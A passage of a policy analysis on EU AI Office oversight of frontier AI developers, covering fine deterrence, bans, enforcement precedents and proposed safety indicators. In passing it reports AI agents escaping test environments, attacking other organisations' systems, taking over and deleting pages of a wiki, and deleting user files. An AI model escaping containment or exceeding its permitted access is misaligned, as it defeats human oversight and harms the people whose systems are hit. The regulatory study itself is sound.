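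On these figures, the maximum fine for Anthropic would rise more than elevenfold on 1 January 2027. It would rise again in 2028 if the company kept growing, so a slow case could end in a larger fine. Anthropic could still afford the fine. Sacra counts $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about 90 times the estimated maximum for 2027.

### What is an early release worth?

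Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts, so it is the best worked example. Nothing here suggests that it has released a model early to avoid its duties.

Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annual sales rate rose by $15 billion between July and October. Suppose that a very successful new model accounts for a rise of that size, and a more modest one for a third of it. In the third quarter, computing and infrastructure cost the company about 58% of its revenue, which leaves 42%. Releasing the successful model three months earlier would therefore bring in:

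$15bn × 3/12 × 0.42 ≈ $1.6 billion

The modest model would bring in about $0.5 billion. Both figures could be too low, because the computing costs include more than serving customers.

Suppose the Commission caught the company, fined it the maximum $1.6 billion and kept the model off the EU market for three months, which might cost another $0.2 billion. If the finding also drove away 1% of the company's business for a year, that would cost about $0.3 billion after subtracting computing costs. The total would be $2.1 billion. The expected cost to the company would be $0.2 billion at a 10% chance of this outcome, and just over $1 billion at a 50% chance.

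| Breach | Gain | Probability needed to deter it, with the maximum fine | Probability needed, with a quarter of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest model, one month early | $175m | 8% | 19% |
| Modest model, three months early | $525m | 25% | 58% |
| Successful model, one month early | $525m | 25% | 58% |
| Successful model, three months early | $1,575m | 75% | No probability is high enough |

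The last column is more realistic. Competition law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, but the Commission's €2.95 billion advertising fine on Google in 2025 was about 1% of Alphabet's turnover in the previous year, and its 2017 Google Shopping fine was about 3%.

The threat of a fine should therefore work for duties that take little time. The Code suggests giving outside evaluators 20 business days, which is about a month. Skipping this step for a modest model would not be worth the risk if the developer thought the Commission had even a one in five chance of catching it. A duty that delayed an important model by a whole quarter would be much harder to enforce with fines.

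The same calculation gives very different results for other companies. OpenAI's maximum fine is about a third lower than Anthropic's, so deterring it from seeking the same gain would require a higher chance of being fined. Google's maximum is $15 billion, more than nine times Anthropic's, because its advertising income counts too. At that maximum, the expected fine would exceed a $1.6 billion gain if the chance of being fined were above about 11%. But if the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, as it did in the advertising case, the fine alone would not outweigh that gain even if it were certain.

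Revenue may also understate how much the owners could gain or lose. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that people familiar with Anthropic's plans expected a stock-market valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At the lower figure, an early release that raised the valuation by 0.11% would gain shareholders as much as the maximum fine would cost. But an investigation that lowered the valuation by 0.11% would lose them the same amount, possibly years before any fine.

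Companies can also gain by enforcing their own rules loosely. Dina reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. Many of these breaches may not have involved dangerous uses, but at that scale, strict policing of customers can cost a developer more than the largest possible fine.

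### How much revenue would a ban put at risk?

None of the three companies publishes its EU revenue from AI models. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). At the October sales rate, that share would be $27 billion a year, which is an upper limit for the EU. ChatGPT has 159 million users in the EU, according to Дорошенко's *ChatGPT заробляє мільярди на рекламі, поки ЄС готує для OpenAI «теплий» прийом*, and more than a billion a week worldwide, according to Sacra. These figures suggest that the EU accounts for roughly 15% of OpenAI's revenue, although Europeans may pay more per head than the average user.

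If the 15% share holds for both companies, about $12 billion of Anthropic's annual revenue and $7.5 billion of OpenAI's would be at risk. A complete ban would cost Anthropic $1 billion in sales each month, so its lost sales would exceed the maximum fine in less than two months. If the computing costs it would save are subtracted, its losses would exceed the fine in about four months.

The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the Commission would restrict a particular model and many customers could go back to the developer's previous one. Anthropic has also been short of computing power, and Sacra reports that the company spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter. It could therefore use the capacity that a ban freed up to serve customers outside the EU.

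Google is harder to assess because Gemini is part of Search, office software and cloud services. A restriction on one Gemini model would not take those products off the market, but Google might have to run them on an older model in Europe.

### Is the threat of a recall credible?

A ban will not deter a developer that expects the Commission to avoid imposing it. European businesses have begun to delegate work to these models. Agents now produce more than half of the output on OpenAI's business platforms in the EU, and their use by small businesses has grown eightfold, according to webindia123's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026). These figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing how much Europe needs its products, and they cover only its customers. Still, a company whose agents handle orders or maintain software could not simply switch them off overnight if a ban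 took effect.

Many customers have alternatives. Sacra writes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models appear. Cornelißen advises German-speaking software teams to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate project risk, and to build their products so that switching models requires only a configuration change. The more companies take this advice, the less disruption a recall would cause.

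American export controls cut European customers off from Anthropic's two strongest models for 19 days in June 2026, and no general breakdown of business or public services followed. That suggests Europe can survive a short interruption. But the models were new, so few organisations depended on them, and other frontier models remained available.

The Commission could therefore credibly threaten to restrict one model from one developer, especially soon after the model's release. A threat to recall the main OpenAI and Anthropic models at the same time would be much less credible, even though both companies had similar incidents in the summer. Businesses, hospitals and ministries would object, and the United States would probably retaliate. Narrower orders are more credible. For instance, the Commission could stop a developer from selling a model's hacking functions to new customers without interrupting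 existing services.

The Commission would have some practical help in enforcing an order banning a model, because Amazon and Google have large businesses in Europe that they would not want to risk by selling a banned model there. The two companies sold 47% of Anthropic's services in 2025, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*.

### Would a ban make Europe safer?

A ban stops people in the EU from misusing a model bought through normal sales channels. It does much less to stop attackers in other countries, who could keep using the model against European targets. European security teams would meanwhile lose a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems, so banning a model with strong hacking abilities could make Europe less safe for a time.

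A sales ban would not have stopped the breaches of July 2026 either, because the models escaped during the developers' own tests. If a developer trains and tests its models in California, a ban from the European market changes what happens in its laboratory only if the company wants to sell in Europe again.

A ban would therefore reduce most of these risks only indirectly, by giving the Commission leverage to demand better containment or stronger safeguards before the model could return. A safeguard built into the model would probably protect users everywhere, since maintaining a separate European version is expensive, while a filter on European accounts would protect far fewer people.

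### What have earlier cases achieved?

The case against X shows that the Commission can finish a politically difficult investigation. It opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 18 December 2023, issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, 718 days after opening the case. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the fine was the first penalty under the law and concerned, among other things, blue checkmarks that could expose users to scams.

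X's companies and Elon Musk have sued separately in the General Court to annul the decision. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) announced on 24 September that the United States had asked to join the case on their side. The next day the Commission said it had a solid case. The final outcome is therefore still uncertain three years after proceedings began.

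Much of this could happen again with an AI developer. Stanciuc reports that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic might open in December. If they do, and they move at the speed of the X case, a fine would follow in late 2028. But the evidence would probably be harder to gather, because the Commission would have to prove that a developer's private risk assessment was inadequate, whereas anyone could see how X sold its checkmarks.

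The Google Shopping case in competition law took even longer. The Commission opened it in November 2010 and spent years discussing commitments with Google without reaching a settlement. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024. Google changed how it displayed shopping results within about three months of the fine, although rivals complained that the change was inadequate.

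The fine itself may not have been the main reason Google changed its conduct. The Commission had ordered Google to end the conduct within 90 days or face daily penalties of up to 5% of Alphabet's average daily worldwide turnover. A company can treat a single fine as the price of its past conduct, but daily penalties make further delay expensive. The Commission has no clear power to impose daily penalties on model providers, so this part of the precedent applies poorly to them.

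Italy's data protection authority got a faster result from an AI company. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had improved its privacy notices, added an age check and given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training. The authority did not impose its €15 million fine until December 2024. OpenAI contested the fine as disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the relevant period.

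In that case, losing one national market for four weeks changed OpenAI's behaviour more than the later fine did. But the demands were cheap to meet, and few Italian organisations relied on ChatGPT in early 2023. A demand to retrain a frontier model or rebuild its test environment would cost far more, and the regulator would now face more pressure from users to drop it.

### Can questions, commitments and publicity do the job?

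Many regulators would object that fines are the wrong measure of their influence. Regulators change conduct mainly through questions, negotiated promises and the threat of embarrassment, and a heavy penalty often means these methods have failed.

Companies have changed their behaviour in response to other EU digital regulation. On 22 April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards in the EU within days, and on 5 August the Commission made TikTok's promise to permanently withdraw them binding. The case took 105 days and involved no fine. Also in August, Ireland's data protection authority went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. X agreed to suspend the practice and made the commitment permanent in September.

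Both companies made their promises under the threat of formal action. TikTok faced a possible suspension order, and X was before a judge. They also had little to lose, since TikTok gave up one feature and X kept its chatbot. These cases are good evidence that a credible threat can persuade a company to make a small concession, but they do not show that dialogue would persuade a developer to postpone its most important model.

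Publicity alone seems to have had little commercial effect so far. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their breaches in July 2026, near the start of the third quarter, and revenue at both companies grew by nearly half during that quarter. 龙 reports that most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contracts, so they were free to leave. Revenue might have grown faster without the breaches. OpenAI's annual sales rate stayed flat from September to November, but no evidence ties that pause to the breaches.

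Commercial pressure may even push developers the other way. According to a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI "remains far off from profitability" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A company in this position has a strong reason to release its next model quickly.

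Anthropic decided to give ENISA access to Mythos before the Commission could demand it. This is the clearest sign of officials influencing a frontier developer under the AI Act, but OpenAI's earlier offer may have influenced the decision as much as the officials did.

Changes in safety practice are harder to find. According to Cornelißen, Regnier said in September that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must state precisely what measures a company plans. Both companies had their own reasons to improve containment after their models attacked other organisations. No published document shows that either company ran an extra test, strengthened a safeguard or delayed a release because the AI Office asked it to.

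## How could we tell whether oversight is reducing frontier risk?

There is no published example of a safety change made at the AI Office's request, but this is only weak evidence of failure, because most dealings between the Office and the companies are confidential. A fair judgement needs better measures, and it needs to distinguish the regulator's activity, developers' conduct and the level of risk. The regulator's activity includes sending requests and hiring staff. Developers' conduct changes when they add a safeguard, delay a release or let outsiders test a model. Risk falls when incidents become rarer or milder, or when a catastrophe becomes less likely.

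The regulator's activity is the easiest thing to count because the regulator keeps the records. In a progress report on Virkkunen's work from January to July 2025, the European Commission (2025) listed results under the AI Act that included guidelines, a template for training summaries, two round tables with member states and a collection of AI literacy practices. It had little else to report because it could not yet compel developers to do anything.

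Regulatory activity is also the weakest evidence that oversight is reducing risk. The number of companies that received requests in August 2026 would be the same if they had all replied with an old policy document. A rise in requests may even mean that companies are answering badly. A count of zero tests is more informative, because a regulator that never tests a model cannot discover its hidden capabilities that way.

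### Why a quiet year proves little

The harms that worry safety researchers most are rare, and some have never happened, so a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that oversight works. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year without oversight, and good oversight halves it. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be 82% (0.98^10) if oversight had no effect and 90% (0.99^10) if it worked. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that oversight worked should raise that estimate to only about 53% after those ten years.

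Smaller incidents are more common, but the number recorded depends on who is looking for them. Because the AI Office has opened new channels for complaints and whistleblowers, reported incidents will probably rise in 2027 even if models behave no worse. In the example below, reports double while actual incidents fall by a fifth.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 80 |
| Share that developers report | 20% | 50% |
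| Incidents that developers report | 20 | 40 |
| Incidents that outside researchers find | 10 | 20 |
| Incidents on both lists | 2 | 10 |

We could use the last two rows to correct the count, with a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. In year 2, developers reported 10 of the 20 incidents that researchers found, or half. If they also reported half of all incidents, their 40 reports would mean there were 80 incidents in total. The same calculation gives 100 for year 1.

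The method requires two independent lists. Severe incidents are more likely to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low. The same happens when a company reports a case only after researchers have published it. Small numbers also make the estimate unstable. With three shared incidents in year 1 instead of two, it would drop from 100 to 67. The four public cases from summer 2026 are far too few for an estimate. But the Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for complete lists of containment breaches, and any earlier breach that surfaces later can be checked against those lists to show how complete they were.

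The number of incidents counted also depends on how an incident is defined. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's summary of a closed discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, distinguishes definitions that require proven damage from those that include near misses. Requiring proven damage leaves out early warnings, but including near misses produces a lot of noise. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the AI Act covered the Hugging Face breach but may not cover future incidents.

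Public incident databases are biased toward failures that the press covers. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an entry in a monitor that classifies incidents from press articles, partly with AI-generated text. The entry counts as an incident because the article reported real damage and described the model as playing a pivotal role. A similar failure that no journalist covered would not appear, so the monitor partly measures press interest in AI.

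Finally, the number of agents at work is growing. If incidents rose by half while hours of use tripled, the rate per hour would halve. That would suggest each agent had become safer, but there would still be more incidents, and the total matters more than the rate for catastrophic risk.

### What other regulators count

Aviation authorities track accidents per million departures to account for traffic growth. This rate is noisy even with tens of millions of flights a year. The International Civil Aviation Organization's figure for scheduled commercial flights rose from 1.87 in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024. Authorities therefore also study near misses. EU law requires pilots, controllers and engineers to report many kinds of safety-related event within 72 hours and largely protects them from punishment for honest mistakes, so a rise in reports may show that people trust the system.

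Nuclear regulators have even fewer accidents to learn from. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates how likely each notable event at a power plant was to lead to reactor core damage if more had gone wrong. An event counts as a "precursor" if that probability was at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. This lets the regulator see whether plants are coming closer to disaster without waiting for one to happen.

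The AI Office could borrow the idea but couldn't be as precise, because nobody has failure rates for the safeguards around an AI agent like those nuclear engineers have for pumps and valves. It could use a cruder scale that gives an incident a higher score when fewer safeguards were still working. An agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed would score low. One that got out, entered another company's systems and stopped only when the victim noticed would score high.

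Bank supervisors check forecasts against results. Under the Basel rules, a bank estimates a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1% of trading days, or about 2.5 days in a year of 250. Supervisors tolerate up to four such days. At five they can raise the bank's capital requirement, and at ten they normally presume that its model is wrong. The Code of Practice similarly has frontier developers estimate when their models will reach a higher risk tier. The Office could check how often those estimates, and the risk ratings in Model Reports, understate the risk.

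Finance also shows the danger of relying on one number. Lehman Brothers reported a main capital ratio of about 11%, far above the minimum, shortly before it collapsed in September 2008.

The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a November 2026 statement by the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers, recommends a similar mix of continuous monitoring, independent evaluations, incident reporting and learning from failures and near misses. Neither the statement nor the Act sets targets.

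### Nine indicators

The failure thresholds in the table are therefore judgements. They are deliberately modest, so that missing one would be hard to excuse.

| Indicator | What it measures | How it could mislead | Reading in December 2026 | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from incident to notification | How quickly the Office learns of trouble | A developer that monitors poorly starts the clock late | Dates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's notices not public; no formal report on RubyGems at least 110 days after the events | The Office learns of a serious incident from the press, or half of all reports miss the Code's deadlines |
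| Share of incidents that outsiders expose | How well developers detect and admit problems | The share also falls if researchers stop looking | Two of the four known cases from summer 2026 | More than a quarter of serious incidents in a year |
| Evaluations with deep access | Whether the Office can look behind a developer's own tests | A count says nothing about quality, and the Office may choose easy cases | None announced; depth of ENISA's access not public | None by August 2027 |
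| Share of frontier models that independent outsiders test before release | Whether somebody else checks the release decision | Tests may be shallow, or the testers may depend on the developer | Unknown | Below 80% of new models with systemic risk |
| Documented changes at the Office's request | Direct influence on conduct | Developers may relabel changes they had already planned | None public | None by the August 2028 review |
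| Coverage of internal deployment | Whether the Office knows about the strongest models in use | A developer may describe an internal model too vaguely to assess | Unknown | An incident is the first the Office hears of a model |
| Time from finding to remedy | How long a known weakness stays open | A developer may declare a problem fixed without a test | Unknown; no remedy publicly confirmed by the Commission | The next flagship model goes on sale before anyone has verified the fix |
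| Risk ratings that prove too low | Whether Model Reports are reliable | Tests of suspicious models alone will exaggerate the error rate | No figures published | More than one in five in a random sample |
| Severe containment breaches | Risk itself, through near misses | Better detection raises the count | At least two developers in July 2026; full lists confidential | A repeat through the same weakness, or no decline over two years once detection is stable |

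Notification times depend on when the clock starts. OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems case by 18 September, according to Euractiv, and may have concluded that there was nothing to report. The Office should record when the incident happened, when the developer noticed it and when the report arrived. A long delay before the developer notices points to poor monitoring, while a long delay between noticing and reporting points to reluctance or a dispute about the law.

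The number of incidents that outsiders find depends on what evidence an agent leaves behind. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers could reconstruct the German wiki's deleted pages because the site had kept its edit history. An agent that misused a company's private server might leave nothing that a researcher could find. Developers could therefore be missing or concealing a larger share of incidents than the known two in four.

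"Deep access" should also be defined strictly, as access to at least the model's internals and a version without its usual safeguards. OpenAI's offer of May 2026 was partly about defensive tools rather than this kind of access. George Osborne presented it as a way to give trusted organisations access to those tools, according to KFGO, an American radio station. ENISA's tests should therefore count only if they are done with this level of access.

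For internal deployment, the indicator should cover the models that a developer's staff use for ordinary work, in any location. An indicator limited to products would have missed the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face breach. The Act may not entitle the Office to reports on such models, so a poor result could be due to a gap in the law.

The accuracy of risk ratings is probably the most informative measure of safety because it can be checked before harm occurs, but checking it requires evaluating randomly chosen models. If the Office tested four models a year and found that three of the first 12 had been rated too low, its best estimate of the error rate would be 25%. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Even so, this estimate would be more useful to the public than another year's count of letters.

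Developers could manipulate any of these measures. For example, a developer could file dozens of trivial incident reports on time to improve its average, or hire a friendly evaluator. Manipulating all nine at once would be harder, particularly if the Office occasionally changed what it checked.

### Would developers have done it anyway?

Even if developers' conduct clearly improves, the AI Office might not be the cause. A developer that adds a hacking test may be preparing for review by the US government, complying with California's SB 53, satisfying an insurer or following its own policy. Large customers also ask about security, and no company wants its models to attack another company.

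It is hard to tell whether oversight contributed to OpenAI's promise of a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI made the promise the day after researchers published their report on the wiki, so the report is the obvious cause. The Code may also have played a part. The incident did not fit neatly into its reporting categories, which may have helped persuade OpenAI that it needed its own rules, although nothing published shows this.

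The Commission's autumn questions to OpenAI and Anthropic do not settle whether oversight is reducing frontier risk either. Complete answers would show how the companies' conduct changed, but the companies could have made every change before the AI Office wrote to them.

It would be easier to tell what oversight had changed if the Office recorded, for each significant change, when it raised the problem, what the developer was already planning, when the change took effect and who confirmed it. The Code provides part of the baseline by requiring Model Reports to outline a developer's plans for the next six months. The Office should not take credit for a safeguard that was already in those plans.

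Comparisons between companies or models are less promising. Researchers could compare companies that signed the Code with Meta, which did not, or models just above the compute threshold with models just below it. But companies that signed may already have been more careful, developers can choose how much compute to use, and only a handful of models are near the threshold. A change that developers make only in Europe would be stronger evidence of EU influence, but the most valuable changes would usually apply everywhere because they alter the model itself.

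Documented changes will also understate the Office's influence. The Office will have no record of a launch that a company postpones because its lawyers expect awkward questions. Competition authorities have the same problem with mergers that companies abandon before notification. In 2007, a study for Britain's Office of Fair Trading surveyed companies and competition lawyers to estimate how many deals the threat of intervention had stopped. An independent researcher could run a similar anonymous survey of safety and compliance staff at AI companies. Some would exaggerate or forget, but their answers would cover effects missing from official records.

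### What must the Commission review and publish?

The law gives the Commission several chances to assess itself, but the important ones will not come soon. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 18 after-the-fact evaluation tasks between 2025 and 2031. The main ones are in *Article 112* (European Commission). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Digital Omnibus left this article unchanged.

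| Deadline | What the Commission must assess | Does Article 112 require publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to amend the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | No |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether to strengthen supervision and governance, among other amendments | No |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office works well and has enough powers and resources | No |
| 2 August 2028 | Progress on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | Yes |
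| 2 August 2029 | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate enforcement agency | Yes |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement during the Act's first years | No |

All of these findings go to the Parliament and the Council, and such reports usually become public anyway. Their timing is a bigger problem because, if METR's estimated doubling time holds, the time horizon of frontier models will grow more than fortyfold between December 2026 and the first review of the Office.

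The Act also requires reviewers to look mostly at matters other than frontier risk. The 2028 report on supervision must cover the resources of national authorities, the fines that member states impose, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. None of these items measures harm from frontier models, and the list omits the Commission's own fines on model providers. Article 112 requires the Office to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels, but only for high-risk uses, banned practices and transparency duties. The review of voluntary codes covers codes of conduct for lower-risk systems but not the Code of Practice.

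The Commission can still examine the Act's effects. Under Article 112, it should take account of AI's effects on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes amendments. The questions in its general guidelines for evaluating EU laws include whether a law achieved its aims and what would have happened without it. But to answer them in 2028, the Office would need to start collecting data now, because nobody can reconstruct a 2026 baseline two years later.

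Outsiders have much less information. The Act protects trade secrets and source code. The Implementing Regulation bars the European Commission from disclosing business secrets it obtains for proceedings unless it finds an overriding interest in disclosure, in which case it must give the owner at least a week to object. Nothing in the regulation requires the Commission to announce a request or an evaluation, or to publish its decisions. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires it to publish its main decisions, including fines.

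Anyone can ask for documents under the EU's general law on public access, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect an investigation or a company's commercial interests. Even basic facts, such as the number of models with systemic risk, are not public, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of those models independent testers examined.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and publishing a weakness in a developer's security before it is fixed would be reckless. Those reasons do not apply to totals and medians. The Office could publish a yearly table with the number of Model Reports, external tests, evaluations and incidents, and the typical time to notification and repair. It already has some of the material, since it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to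 the advisory forum in November, according to Uuk. With only about a dozen developers, readers might guess which company was behind an unusual figure, so the Office could delay the most sensitive entries until the developer had fixed the problem.
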